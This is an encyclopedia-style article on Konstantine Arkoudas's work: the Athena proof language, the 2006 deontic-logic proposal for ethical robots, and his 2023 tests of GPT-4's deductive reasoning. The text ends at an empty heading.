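# Konstantine Arkoudas on machine-checked proof, ethical robots and whether GPT-4 can reason

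## Arkoudas's career and his idea of a proof

Konstantine Arkoudas is a computer scientist who works on formal logic and artificial intelligence. He designed Athena, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer checks. In 2005 and 2006 he, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello proposed that robots should do only what they can prove to be ethically permitted. In *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023), he argued that GPT-4, then the most capable large language model (a neural network that generates text), could not reason at all. Both arguments depend on an exact idea of what a proof is, which he had worked out by the end of his doctorate.

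According to his web page, Arkoudas earned his first degree, in computer science with a minor in philosophy, from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) in 1993. He then earned master's degrees in both subjects, and in 2000 he received a doctorate in computer science from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His thesis, *Denotational proof languages* (2000), supervised by Olin Shivers, introduced the family of languages to which Athena belongs. After a short time at a start-up in Manhattan, he returned to MIT for two years of postdoctoral work. He later held a research post in RPI's cognitive science department, where he and Bringsjord worked in the same AI laboratory. He then moved to Telcordia Research Labs, a descendant of Bell Labs, to work on AI and on uses of logic in the telecommunications industry. By August 2023 he was at Dyania Health.

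### Entailment and deduction

Suppose an argument has two premises, "if P then Q" and "not Q". P might stand for "the valve is open" and Q for "the tank is filling". Each can be true or false, which gives four possible cases. The first premise rules out the case where P is true and Q is false, and the second rules out both cases where Q is true. In the only remaining case, P and Q are both false, so "not P" is true. The premises therefore *entail* "not P", which means that the conclusion is true in every possible case where all the premises are true.

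If the second premise is Q instead, the premises do not entail P, however natural the inference may sound. The tank may be filling from another pipe while the valve is shut, in which case both premises are true and the conclusion is false.

Checking cases one by one soon becomes unworkable. Thirty letters give more than a billion cases, and statements about all numbers can involve infinitely many. *Deduction* avoids this by drawing conclusions that the premises entail and justifying them step by step. Each step of a proof applies an inference rule to premises or earlier results. The best-known rule, modus ponens, derives Q from P and "if P then Q". A rule is *sound* if it never leads from truths to a falsehood, and a chain of sound steps has the same property.

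None of this establishes that the premises are true, so someone still has to look at the tank. The logical form of a sentence also doesn't capture the meaning of its words. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) illustrate this in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* with a man called Tom. "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall" by form alone, whatever the adjectives mean. But "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only because of what "thin" and "overweight" mean. A program that works on form needs that connection as an extra premise, which a person has to supply.

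Much ordinary reasoning does not look deductive. People generalise from samples and guess at causes, and their conclusions can be wrong even when their premises are true. In 2023 Arkoudas followed the usual textbook division between such inferences and deduction, and tested GPT-4 only on deduction, broadly understood. Three years later Arkoudas and Batzoglou called the division "of questionable stability and value". One of their examples is linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. If one assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, and fixes the kind of line and the measure of error, the prediction for a new case follows deductively. It remains uncertain whether the assumptions suit the problem.

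This makes deduction more widely useful than it first appears, but the difficult part of many real problems is choosing the assumptions, and a proof cannot be used to show that they were chosen well. Arkoudas and Batzoglou accept that logic alone does not determine which assumptions to make. They deny that this reveals a separate, inductive kind of inference, since mathematicians have also had doubts about their axioms.

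### A proof as a program

In a denotational proof language, a proof is a program. Running it either produces a theorem or ends in an error, so running a proof checks it. Each proof runs relative to an *assumption base*, a finite set of formulas assumed to hold at that point in the proof. The base grows as the proof derives new results and shrinks when a temporary supposition ends.

The easiest place to see this is NDL, a small natural-deduction language that Arkoudas designed and that forms a part of Athena. Arkoudas and Batzoglou define it by a function I(D, β), where D is a proof and β an assumption base. The value of the function is a formula or an error. Apart from notation for naming intermediate results and stating expected conclusions, proofs take three forms:

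1. A rule application. NDL has 24 built-in rules. Modus ponens, for instance, requires two formulas of the right shape, both in β, and returns the conclusion.
2. A conditional proof, "assume p, then D". The interpreter adds p to β and runs D. If D yields q, the whole yields "if p then q", and p leaves the base.
3. A composition, "D₁; D₂". The interpreter runs D₁ and adds its result to β before it runs D₂.

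The table shows the steps of a proof of "not P" from the two premises about the valve and the tank. The proof is by contradiction, which means assuming the opposite of the conclusion and showing that this leads to an absurdity. The arrow stands for "if ... then" and ¬ for "not".

| Step | Assumption base at the start of the step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Suppose P | P → Q, ¬Q | P enters the base |
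| 2. Apply modus ponens to P → Q and P | P → Q, ¬Q, P | Q |
| 3. Set Q against ¬Q | P → Q, ¬Q, P, Q | Contradiction |
| 4. Close the supposition | P → Q, ¬Q | ¬P |

*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) gives a version that starts from an empty base and assumes the two premises along the way. It proves the single theorem (P → Q) → (¬Q → ¬P), which Logic Theorist, an early AI program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, had proved in 1956.

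If the proof omits step 1, the run stops with an error at step 2, because that step applies modus ponens to P → Q and P, and P is not in the base. Applying modus ponens directly to P → Q and ¬Q to get ¬P also fails. Both formulas are in the base, but the rule's second argument has to be the "if" part of the first, which is P. Using Q again after step 4 fails too, even if the proof is correct up to that point, because Q depended on the supposition and left the base with it.

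In the first two cases the premises still entail ¬P, so the conclusion the writer wanted is correct, but the interpreter rejects the proof because its steps do not validly derive that conclusion.

Two results connect the interpreter to entailment. If I(D, β) = p, then β entails p, so a successful run never yields a conclusion that does not follow. Conversely, if β entails p, then I(D, β) = p for some proof D, so every conclusion that does follow has a proof in the language. The second result shows only that a proof exists, and a person or a program still has to find it.

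Unlike NDL, full Athena handles statements about "all" and "some", has built-in support for mathematical induction, and lets users write *methods*, which are programs that construct proofs. A method may search, try alternatives or call itself. In *Type-omega DPLs* (2001), Arkoudas explained that this freedom doesn't compromise soundness, because the syntax separates deductions from ordinary computations and the interpreter checks each deduction against the assumption base as it runs. But evaluation is no longer certain to reach an outcome. According to *Equational and Inductive Reasoning for Maude in Athena* (Sanabria, Varela and colleagues, 2026), it can end in a value or an error, or never end.

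Athena can handle more than textbook exercises. In *Verifying a file system implementation*, Arkoudas, Zee and colleagues used it to prove that a basic Unix-like file system, which scatters each file over fixed-size disk blocks, behaves exactly like a simple specification in which each file is a sequence of bytes. The proof took one and a half person-months. It has 283 lemmas and theorems in roughly 5,000 lines, and a high-end PC of the time checked it in about nine minutes. Athena passed many of the tedious steps to automated theorem provers, calling them more than 2,000 times. The team worked out the axioms about the file system by hand from pseudocode, so the proof would not catch a mistake in that translation or in a real program based on the pseudocode.

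According to the Athena project page, a colleague, Alexandru Salcianu, persuaded Arkoudas to release Athena as free software. Arkoudas and David Musser later based a 941-page textbook on it, *Fundamental Proof Methods in Computer Science* (2017), which teaches students to read and write proofs. The language has stayed in use. Sanabria and colleagues, for example, built a tool that translates specifications from Maude, another formal language, into Athena so that people can prove properties of them.

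### Finding a proof and checking one

*Proof checking* means mechanically testing whether every step of a given proof is valid. Finding a proof is usually much harder. Arkoudas reported in *Type-alpha DPLs* (2001) that, for the simple class of languages that includes NDL, checking time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. There is no comparable guarantee for finding a proof, because once a logic can express "all" and "some", no algorithm can decide in every case whether given premises entail a given conclusion.

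Arkoudas set out a practical use for this difference in *Certified Computation* (2001). An ordinary program returns only an answer, so the user has to trust the program or test it. He proposed that a program should also return a proof that its answer is correct. His smallest example decides whether a number is even or odd. The conventional version works down to zero, then switches its answer between "even" and "odd" once for each number on the way back up. The certifying version relies on three axioms: zero is even, the successor of an even number is odd, and the successor of an odd number is even. Given 2, it returns the theorem that 2 is even and, on request, a five-line derivation from the axioms.

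Both versions give the same verdict, but with the second, a sceptic can run the derivation through a checker without reading the program that produced it. Arkoudas called this a reduction of trust, because the sceptic has to believe only the axioms, the rules and the checker, however the proof was produced. The second version needs extra computing at each step. In his experience the extra was usually modest relative to the original work, though he had no general result to show that.

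Philosophers had been arguing about computer proofs since the 1970s because of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computation too long for any person to go through. Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that such a proof cannot give a priori knowledge, which does not rest on observation or experiment, because readers have to trust the machine's work. The distinction between finding a proof and checking it greatly weakens this objection. In 2005 a general-purpose proof system checked Georges Gonthier's proof of the theorem from beginning to end, so doubters no longer had to trust special-purpose search programs.

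Duede and Davey have since asked the same question about language models. They regard the models' opacity as an obstacle to a priori knowledge, and argue that attaching a proof checker that automates human forms of checking removes the obstacle.

### Why a right answer is not enough

Arkoudas holds AI systems to the same standard. He wrote in *GPT-4 Can't Reason* that reasoning means deriving the right answer "for the right reasons", and he saw no proper way to assess a system's reasoning without asking it to explain its output. His main worry about bare answers is that a system can get them right without reasoning. It may have encountered the question before, or it may have picked up a pattern in the wording that happens to go with the correct option. In the second case, its score is a poor guide to how it will do on problems without that pattern. Arkoudas and Batzoglou add that mathematicians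 normally reject a result reached by faulty reasoning, even if the final number is correct.

The standard applies to what a system can produce, however it does so. Arkoudas found it implausible that predicting text would lead to robust reasoning, since people do not seem to solve problems that way. But he treated this as an empirical question, to be settled by testing particular systems, and he allowed that a machine might match a human engineer's solutions by different means. This fits his view of proofs, in which any method of search is acceptable if the result passes the check.

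This standard is demanding for everyday thought. Most people would say that someone who notices a tank is not filling and concludes that the valve is shut has reasoned well, though that person might explain the reasoning badly if asked. One can accept that mathematics and safety-critical software need valid derivations and still doubt that a bad explanation proves an absence of reasoning. Arkoudas answers that justification is part of reasoning, and that proficiency in it takes training most people never get.

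The *logicist approach* to AI builds this standard into the machine. Designers represent a system's knowledge as logical formulas, and the system acts on what it can prove from them. Every decision then comes with a derivation that people can inspect, provided someone has managed to formalize the relevant knowledge. The robot proposal of 2005 and 2006 takes this approach.

A *large language model* (LLM) such as GPT-4, by contrast, is a neural network that developers train to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). The system adds one of them to the passage and repeats the process. Nobody gives the network a list of premises or inference rules, and whatever logical skill it has comes from training. Developers train newer models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, and allow more computation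 before the final answer. An LLM can still write a proof in English or in NDL, and a program can check the NDL version against its premises just as it would check a person's proof.

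## Robots that act only on what they can prove permissible

Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello first applied the logicist approach to robot ethics in *Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic*, a paper for a 2005 symposium on machine ethics held by AAAI, the American society for AI research. A general account of the method followed in *IEEE Intelligent Systems* in 2006. In it, Bringsjord and colleagues asked how people could know in advance that robots that might one day work in hospitals and on battlefields would behave ethically. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had argued that nobody could know this. Arkoudas later dismissed fears of rogue AI because he thought the machines could not reason, but in 2006 he and his colleagues treated the danger as an engineering problem that they hoped to solve with formal proof.

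In a talk that year, Bringsjord (2006), in *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, divided the method into four steps:

1. Human overseers choose an ethical theory, principles or rules.
2. Engineers write this code in a *deontic logic*, a logic with operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden.
3. They mechanize the logic, so that a computer can work with proofs in it.
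4. The robot performs an action only if there is a proof that the code permits it.

A robot needs facts as well as its ethical code to prove that it may give an injection. Engineers therefore add general truths, such as those about the order of events in time, and facts about the robot's surroundings, such as the hospital's floor plan. The method succeeds if the robot takes only permissible actions and performs every relevant obligatory one, "subject to ties and conflicts among available actions".

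The three preferred proof to testing because a robot can pass every test and still misbehave later. Bringsjord told his audience that logic was "our only hope". In the journal article, he and his colleagues said only that they saw no other workable approach, without claiming that none existed.

### A logic of duties

Standard deontic logic adds one operator, ○, to ordinary propositional logic. ○P means that P ought to be the case. P is forbidden if ○¬P holds, and permitted if it does not. Two axioms govern the operator:

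- ○(P → Q) → (○P → ○Q). If it ought to be that P implies Q, and P ought to be the case, then Q ought to be the case.
- ○P → ¬○¬P. If P ought to be the case, its opposite is not also obligatory.

A further rule makes every theorem obligatory, which is harmless, since theorems are true in every possible case anyway.

The formula ○P doesn't identify who has to act. In *Agency and deontic logic*, Horty (2001) argued that "the agent ought to do this" can differ from "it ought to be that the agent does this". Arkoudas and his colleagues adopted his logic, which has two operators suited to robots. ΔαP means that agent α sees to it that P, and ⊙αP means that α ought to see to it that P.

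In Horty's account of duty, an agent's choice narrows down what can happen but rarely settles it, because others are choosing too. Each possible outcome has a value. One choice *dominates* another if it does at least as well whatever the others do, and better in at least one case. If an agent has finitely many choices, it ought to see to it that P if every undominated choice guarantees P.

*Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) illustrates such a logic with two cyclists, Jade and Kai, riding towards each other on a two-lane road. Each can keep left or right, and they collide if one keeps left and the other right. If only collisions matter, neither of Jade's choices dominates, because left is better only if Kai also keeps left. Dominance alone therefore gives Jade no duty to keep left. British traffic law does require her to keep left, and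 if both riders obey it, they pass safely.

Yuko Murakami worked out axioms for a simplified version of the logic in 2004 and showed that an algorithm can settle every question expressible in it. Under these axioms, an agent's duties never contradict each other. "Ought" also implies "can", so if an agent α ought to see to it that P, α has a choice that guarantees P. Agents are independent, which means that no agent's choice can take away an option that another has at the same moment.

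To use this logic in Athena, Arkoudas and his colleagues had to describe it in Athena's terms. The 2006 article gives a simplified method that treats each deontic formula as an object. In it, n(term) stands for "not term", o(r1, n(term)) for "R1 ought to see to it that not term", and T(...) states that the formula in brackets is a theorem. An ordinary prover can then reason about duties without any built-in notion of duty. The team chose a natural-deduction style, like that of NDL, so that human overseers could follow the proofs. Many automated provers instead use resolution, whose output few people can read.

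### Two robots in intensive care

The example is set in an intensive care unit in 2020, which was 14 years away at the time of writing. Robot R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support but regaining strength. Robot R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but in extreme pain, and needs a very expensive drug. Bringsjord and colleagues consider two actions, both wrong by ordinary standards. *Term* means ending H1's life support without authorization, to obtain organs for five other people. *Delay* means holding back H2's drug to save the hospital money.

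Of the four candidate codes, J and J\* express a harsh utilitarianism, and O and O\* express something closer to common sense. J\* and O\* extend J and O to both robots.

| Code | What R1 ought to do | What R2 ought to do | Does the best outcome provably follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | End life support | No duty stated | No |
| O | No duty stated | Give the drug promptly | No |
| J\* | End life support | Delay the drug | No |
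| O\* | Keep life support on | Give the drug promptly | Yes |

People also supply a ranking of outcomes. In the best outcome, written (+!!), H1 stays on life support and H2 gets the drug. Delaying the drug alone is bad, ending life support alone is worse, and doing both is worst.

The proof for O\* is short. O\* includes O, which implies that R2 ought not to delay, and adds that R1 ought not to end life support. The proof assumes that the robots meet their obligations, so "ought to see to it" becomes "sees to it" in both cases. The rule for the best outcome then yields (+!!).

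A "no" in the table means only that the best outcome does not follow from that code. Under O, for example, R1 has no stated duty and might well keep H1 alive. O\* is the only one of the four codes that guarantees the best outcome, but Bringsjord and colleagues overstate this result when they write that the outcome can be obtained *only* under O\*.

The assumption of obedience matters more. Formally, it covers only "stringent" obligations, in which a robot is obliged to see to it that it is obliged. But in the version of the logic that Lyon and van Berkel use, an agent has the same duties in every situation possible at a given moment, so every duty is stringent. The proof therefore assumes that the robots do whatever they ought to do, and gives no reason to believe that they will.

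The example also compares whole codes, whereas the method requires proofs about particular actions. Such a proof is easy to give here. Under O\*, R1 ought to keep life support on. Because duties are consistent, R1 has no duty to turn it off, so keeping it on is permissible.

Bringsjord and colleagues reported implementing and demonstrating the example. They had earlier mechanized an epistemic logic, which deals with what agents know. Lyon and van Berkel call the 2005 encoding an important first step. The encoding let a computer check proofs in Horty's logic, but it had no search procedure guaranteed to finish. The rest was a proposal. R1 and R2 were imaginary, and people still had to translate the code and the facts into formulas. They also had to help with the reasoning because, as Bringsjord put it in his talk, machines are "such dim reasoners".

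### Who chooses, and what if duties conflict?

Bringsjord and colleagues deliberately favour no ethical theory. Overseers could combine several, taking a utilitarian view of painkiller doses and a duty-based view of mercy killing. This neutrality makes the robot only as good as the ethical code it is given. Under J\*, R1 could prove that ending H1's life support is permissible, and a checker would accept the proof. The ranking of outcomes doesn't solve the problem, since people choose that too. Someone who valued the five organ recipients' survival above H1's would rank the outcomes differently.

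Hospital staff can at least read and dispute an explicit code before the robots start work. The three advised against using robots in life-or-death situations when nobody can state the governing principles in clear English.

Even a good ethical code runs into difficulty when someone breaks it, as Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledged. They illustrated the problem with a puzzle Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Jones, a surgeon, ought to perform a lifesaving operation. It ought to be that if Jones operates, he tells the patient that he is going to. If he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will. In fact, he doesn't operate.

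All four statements could be true of a real hospital. But by the first axiom above, the first two entail that Jones ought to tell the patient. The last two entail that he ought not to. The second axiom rules out having both duties, so standard deontic logic yields a contradiction. Murakami (2004), in *Utilitarian Deontic Logic*, found that the operators in Horty's logic obey the same general laws as the standard ones, and so lead to the same paradoxes.

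This is dangerous for a robot, because in classical logic a contradiction entails every statement. A robot that reasoned from Jones's situation could prove any action permissible, so the safeguard would fail when a human colleague had behaved badly. Arkoudas and his colleagues said they were adapting logics that could handle such cases.

Duties can conflict even if nobody has done wrong. The RAIR Lab, Bringsjord's laboratory at RPI, describes a robot that has a duty to help all injured soldiers but has only one health pack for two of them. In Horty's logic, the duties to help each soldier combine into a duty to help both, and since "ought" implies "can", the robot must be able to help both. It can't with one health pack, so the premises contradict each other. Lyon and van Berkel's procedure can check whether an agent can fulfil all its duties together. This would reveal the conflict but not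 which soldier to help.

A robot can also go wrong if an engineer describes an action too loosely. Murakami (2007), in *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel*, discusses Ross's paradox, in which a duty to post a letter entails, in standard deontic logic, a duty to post it or burn it. Likewise, if posting the letter is permitted, so is "posting or burning it", which a robot could do by burning it. The robot therefore needs a proof that the specific action it will take is permissible.

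### False premises and missing proofs

The most damaging objection to the proposal concerns the facts that go into the proof. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs imagines a robot whose only rule is not to knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. The robot refuses the operator's order to knock down a red tower, which belongs to someone else. The operator then steers it in front of the red tower and orders it to go straight. It obeys and hits the tower, because nobody had told it that going straight would knock the tower down.

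Adding that rule does not help if the red tower is hidden behind another, or if a neighbouring tower might topple into it. This is a form of the *frame problem*, the difficulty of telling which consequences of an action matter without examining all of them. Requiring proof of permissibility solves the problem only if engineers have not already listed "go straight" as permissible. If they have, the robot can prove that going straight is permissible, and the tower will still fall.

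Briggs's operator can also lie. One version of the robot believes the operator's claim that its sensor is broken and the red tower is green. An improved version trusts its sensor, but believes the operator's claim that the owner has given the tower away. A third stops believing its operator after any unethical order, so it becomes useless when an honest user has forgotten which tower is which. Briggs concludes that the robot has to infer what people believe and intend. The robot's ethical reasoning is faultless in all these cases, so better proof methods would not help.

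Time is another constraint. Bringsjord and colleagues estimated that a robot would need no more than about four million formulas, and pointed out that existing systems could already reason over sets of that size quickly enough. But the number of formulas is a poor guide to difficulty. Lyon and van Berkel report that deciding questions in the underlying logic of choice, for several agents, is NEXPTIME-complete, which means that no algorithm can answer all such questions in a time that grows only as a fixed power of their length. Typical hospital questions may be far easier than the worst case, but the 2006 article gives no timings.

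Richer ethical codes are even harder for a robot to reason with. Asimov's First Law, that a robot may not harm a human or let one come to harm, requires statements about all robots, all humans and all harmful states. Murakami's logic cannot express these statements. Stronger logics can, but they lack the guarantee that an algorithm can decide every question.

If a robot finds no proof either way, the 2006 method suspends its behaviour while people investigate. This works well for preventing harmful acts, such as ending life support, but badly for ensuring that robots carry out their duties. While R2 waits for a verdict, H2 lies in pain without the drug, an outcome O\* is supposed to prevent. Under O, which gives R1 no duty, R1 can prove neither that ending life support is permissible nor that keeping it on is. Engineers have to make an ethical choice about what a suspended robot goes on doing.

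Lyon and van Berkel remove part of the uncertainty with a procedure that always finishes and returns either a proof or a counter-model, a possible situation where the premises hold and the conclusion fails. Overseers could see from the counter-model which premise was missing. Lyon and van Berkel accept that such methods may be too slow for real-time decisions.

### Principles or examples

The 2005 AAAI symposium also included a paper by Wendell Wallach, Colin Allen and Iva Smit on two ways of making machines moral. A *top-down* approach gives the machine explicit principles, as Arkoudas and his colleagues proposed. A *bottom-up* approach has it learn how to behave from examples or feedback. Wallach and Allen later recommended combining the two.

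Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, argue for a strict division of labour. They write that Bringsjord and his collaborators were, to their knowledge, the first to represent philosophical principles explicitly in deontic logic. They object to purely bottom-up systems because how people behave does not establish how they ought to behave. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, learned from Twitter users and began to repeat their racist remarks. Choosing better teachers would not fully solve the problem, since research has found that professional ethicists' judgments are also open to bias.

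In their scheme, principles generate a *test proposition* for each plan, and observation determines whether it is true. Suppose an ambulance uses its siren whenever that gets it to its destination sooner. One of their principles, derived from Kant, requires that the plan could still work if everyone adopted it. The test proposition is that sirens would still speed up ambulances if every ambulance followed this plan. If surveys of drivers showed that people would start to ignore the sirens, the plan would fail the test.

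The scheme uses popular opinion as evidence about what would happen, but not to decide what is right. It also lets the machine gather some of the facts that Briggs found missing. But the result depends on how the plan is worded. For example, a plan to use the ambulance's siren only in emergencies probably passes. Kim and colleagues ask for the most general reasons that the agent takes to justify the action, but a designer still has to identify those reasons. They also borrow logical notation without defining a system of proof, so their examples lack the machine-checked derivations that Athena provided. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics (2026)* addresses the problem of proof with a dedicated logic for Kant's test.

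### Later logics for ethical machines

Bringsjord continued the programme without Arkoudas, mainly with Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu. Their main tool is the *deontic cognitive event calculus*, a logic that combines duties with events and with what agents know, believe and intend. It builds on Bringsjord's work with Arkoudas. In 2008 the two used a version of it to formalize the false-belief task, which tests whether a child understands that someone else can be mistaken. Briggs found that robots that reason only about duties lack this kind of ability.

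Representing intentions also allows for subtler ethical codes. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, formalized a principle that sometimes permits an action with both good and bad effects. In its usual form, it requires that the harm be neither the agent's goal nor a means to it, and that the good outweigh the harm. The principle might permit giving a strong painkiller with a foreseen risk. It would not permit ending H1's life support to obtain her organs, however many people they saved, because her death would be the means of obtaining them.

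In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) considered an agent that has to solve an ethical problem using inconsistent reports from other agents. A logic in which one contradiction proves everything would be useless to such an agent. In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord address the obedience that the hospital example took for granted. They warn that ethical control outside the operating system would be "dangerously brittle". Other software would find it harder to bypass control inside the operating system, though this placement wouldn't correct a false premise.

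Researchers in 2025 and 2026 still used deontic logic but often attached it to systems that learn or plan by other means. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture (2025)* gives an agent trained by reinforcement learning an ethics module that reasons about norms. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents (2025)* draws on Horty's work to constrain what such an agent learns. In these designs, the agent learns its skills and logic limits what it may do, so engineers need not write down everything the robot knows.

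The logic has also become better at handling conflicting rules. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) expresses robot laws as *defeasible* rules, which apply unless a stronger rule overrides them. The rules can also state a fallback duty, which takes effect only after someone violates the original duty and so need not contradict it. An engineer could write Jones's case as a duty to operate and, failing that, a duty not to promise the operation.

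Other work drops the sharp boundary between permitted and forbidden. *Mechanical Conscience (2026)* expresses compliance with each norm as a number, which a robot's control system can use to adjust its movements continuously. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms (2026)* handles uncertainty in ethical rules with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Degrees suit questions such as how close a robot may come to a frightened patient. But someone must then decide how much compliance is enough, a choice that the 2006 method avoided by requiring a proof.

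## The test of GPT-4: definition, problems and disputed results

Arkoudas tested two generations of OpenAI's language models in 2023. In January he drafted his account of the first test, *ChatGPT is no Stochastic Parrot* (2023), which the journal *Philosophy & Technology* later published as a commentary. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March.

In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues used the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings words together by probability, without understanding their meaning. Arkoudas thought the label no longer fit ChatGPT. He tested it on everyday physics, other people's beliefs, spatial problems and several other subjects, and concluded that such systems build genuine abstractions and can be creative. He also found their reasoning far more limited than people commonly thought.

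The full title continues "But it also Claims that 1 is Greater than 1". No number is greater than itself, so this is false in every possible case. Arkoudas later explained that such an error is harder to prevent than a wrong date or an invented book, because a search engine can supply a missing fact about the world but can't make a new argument consistent.

### Deduction, liberally understood

In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Arkoudas defined reasoning as making arguments and, more importantly, justifying them. He restricted the test to deduction because it has clear standards of correctness, but he counted three things as deduction that a logic textbook might leave out:

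- Finding a counter-model that refutes an argument. The search may be guesswork, but one can check the result deductively.
- Calculation, since working out a product amounts to deriving an equation from the definition of multiplication.
- Common sense, which he treated as deduction from unstated premises.

In one of Arkoudas's common-sense problems, Mable had a pulse at 9 AM and a blood pressure reading at 7 PM, and died at 11 PM. GPT-4 had to say whether she was alive at noon. The answer is yes, given the unstated premise that people who die do not come back to life, but GPT-4 answered that it was impossible to say definitively.

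Arkoudas set 21 problems like this one, on subjects from arithmetic to seating plans, instead of using a large test set. One reason was *contamination*, the presence of a test problem, or a close variant of it, in a model's training data. OpenAI had checked for it by searching the training data for three random 50-character strings from each exam question. Arkoudas pointed out that this check misses reworded problems. He said he had made up most of his own problems and altered the rest to make them harder to recognize. Another reason was that the large test sets consisted mostly of multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, which do not require a derivation.

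He therefore asked GPT-4 for explanations, pointed out mistakes and asked again. He was the only judge of the results, and by his account GPT-4 solved none of the 21 problems. He printed the conversations at length, so readers can check his verdicts.

### Nine ways to order four tasks

GPT-3.5 had already failed one of the problems in January. Someone has to do four tasks, T1 to T4, one after another. T2 must come before T4, and if T1 comes before T3, T4 must be last. How many orders are possible? The answer is nine:

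| Case | Valid orders |
|---|---|
| T1 before T3, so T4 is last | T1 T2 T3 T4; T1 T3 T2 T4; T2 T1 T3 T4 |
| T3 before T1, so T2 only has to precede T4 | T2 T3 T1 T4; T3 T2 T1 T4; T3 T1 T2 T4; T3 T2 T4 T1; T2 T4 T3 T1; T2 T3 T4 T1 |

GPT-4 first answered four and listed four valid orders, but its argument for them was invalid. It listed T2 T1 T3 T4 under the case where T1 comes *after* T3. In that case it also considered only orders ending in T4, although T4 didn't have to be last.

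Arkoudas then suggested the five missing orders one at a time. GPT-4 accepted each and raised its total by one, until the list was complete at nine. When he asked whether there were any others, GPT-4 gave wrong ones.

### Who killed Aunt Agatha?

The longest conversation is about a murder in Dreadbury Mansion, whose only residents are Aunt Agatha, the butler and Charles. One of them killed Agatha. A killer always hates the victim and is never richer than the victim. Charles hates no one that Agatha hates. Agatha hates everyone except the butler. The butler hates everyone Agatha hates and everyone who is not richer than Agatha. No one hates everyone, and Agatha is not the butler.

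It follows that Agatha killed herself:

1. Agatha hates everyone except the butler, and she is not the butler, so she hates herself.
2. Charles hates no one that Agatha hates, so he does not hate her and is not the killer.
3. The butler hates everyone Agatha hates, which is everyone but himself. If he hated himself too, he would hate everyone, and no one does. So he does not hate himself.
4. The butler hates everyone not richer than Agatha. Since he does not hate himself, he must be richer than Agatha, so he is not the killer either.

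GPT-4 correctly ruled out Charles, on the ground that Agatha hates herself. A few lines later it ruled out Agatha on the ground that she does not hate herself, and named the butler as the killer. When Arkoudas pointed out the contradiction, GPT-4 replied that "everyone" usually means everyone else, which is a fair reading of ordinary English, and then declared the premises inconsistent. To reach that conclusion, it argued that because Agatha doesn't hate herself, the butler doesn't hate her. That doesn't follow, since the butler may hate people Agatha doesn't.

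Arkoudas explained that "everyone" included Agatha. GPT-4 then argued that because no one hates everyone, Agatha cannot hate herself, as though hating everyone except the butler still counted as hating everyone. It withdrew this step when he explained the mistake, but used it again a few replies later. Its answer about the butler's wealth compared with Agatha's changed from unknown to equal, then to poorer, back to equal, and finally to richer. It still concluded that the butler had killed her, although under the premises a killer cannot be richer than the victim.

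The ambiguity of "everyone" might excuse GPT-4's first wrong verdict, but not its later answers, because by then it had the intended meaning and still contradicted itself.

### Proving a compiler correct

A compiler translates programs from one language into another. The compiler in Arkoudas's hardest problem turns arithmetic expressions into commands for a simple machine that keeps a stack, a pile of numbers that grows and shrinks only at the top. "Push 7" puts 7 on top, and "add" replaces the top two numbers with their sum. To translate e₁ + e₂, the compiler writes the commands for e₂, then those for e₁, then "add". For 7 − 2, it writes "push 2", "push 7", "subtract". The machine then subtracts the second number from the top one and gets 5.

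The task was to prove or disprove that exec(T(e), empty) = val(e) for every expression e. Here T(e) is the commands compiled from e, val(e) is the value of e, and exec(P, S) is the number the machine returns after running program P from stack S.

The claim is true, and the usual way to prove it is *structural induction*, which GPT-4 chose. This means proving the claim for single numbers, then showing that if it holds for e₁ and e₂, it also holds for e₁ + e₂ and the other combinations. But the assumption about e₁ covers only T(e₁) running alone from an empty stack. In the compiled sum, T(e₁) starts with the value of e₂ already on the stack, and "add" comes after it, so the assumption does not apply and the proof cannot continue.

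The remedy is to prove something stronger. Let S be any stack and C any remaining commands, and write @ for joining programs and n::S for S with n on top. The stronger claim is

exec(T(e) @ C, S) = exec(C, val(e)::S).

In words, the compiled code puts the value of e on top of whatever was there before, and the machine carries on. The assumption now applies at each stage of the sum:

- exec(T(e₂) @ T(e₁) @ [add] @ C, S)
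- = exec(T(e₁) @ [add] @ C, val(e₂)::S)
- = exec([add] @ C, val(e₁)::val(e₂)::S)
- = exec(C, (val(e₁) + val(e₂))::S)

If C and S are both empty, this gives the original claim. Arkoudas describes the remedy as adding a variable for the stack. The claim also has to allow for the commands that follow, because exec returns a number, not a stack.

GPT-4 did not find the stronger claim, a task Arkoudas called "a genuinely tall order". Simpler mistakes troubled him more. GPT-4 used the result of one run, a number, as the starting stack for the next, and it repeated the mistake after he explained why this made no sense. He also altered the compiler to translate e₁ before e₂, so that it computed 7 − 2 as 2 − 7, which is −5. GPT-4 produced a proof that this compiler was correct too.

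### Contradiction and repetition

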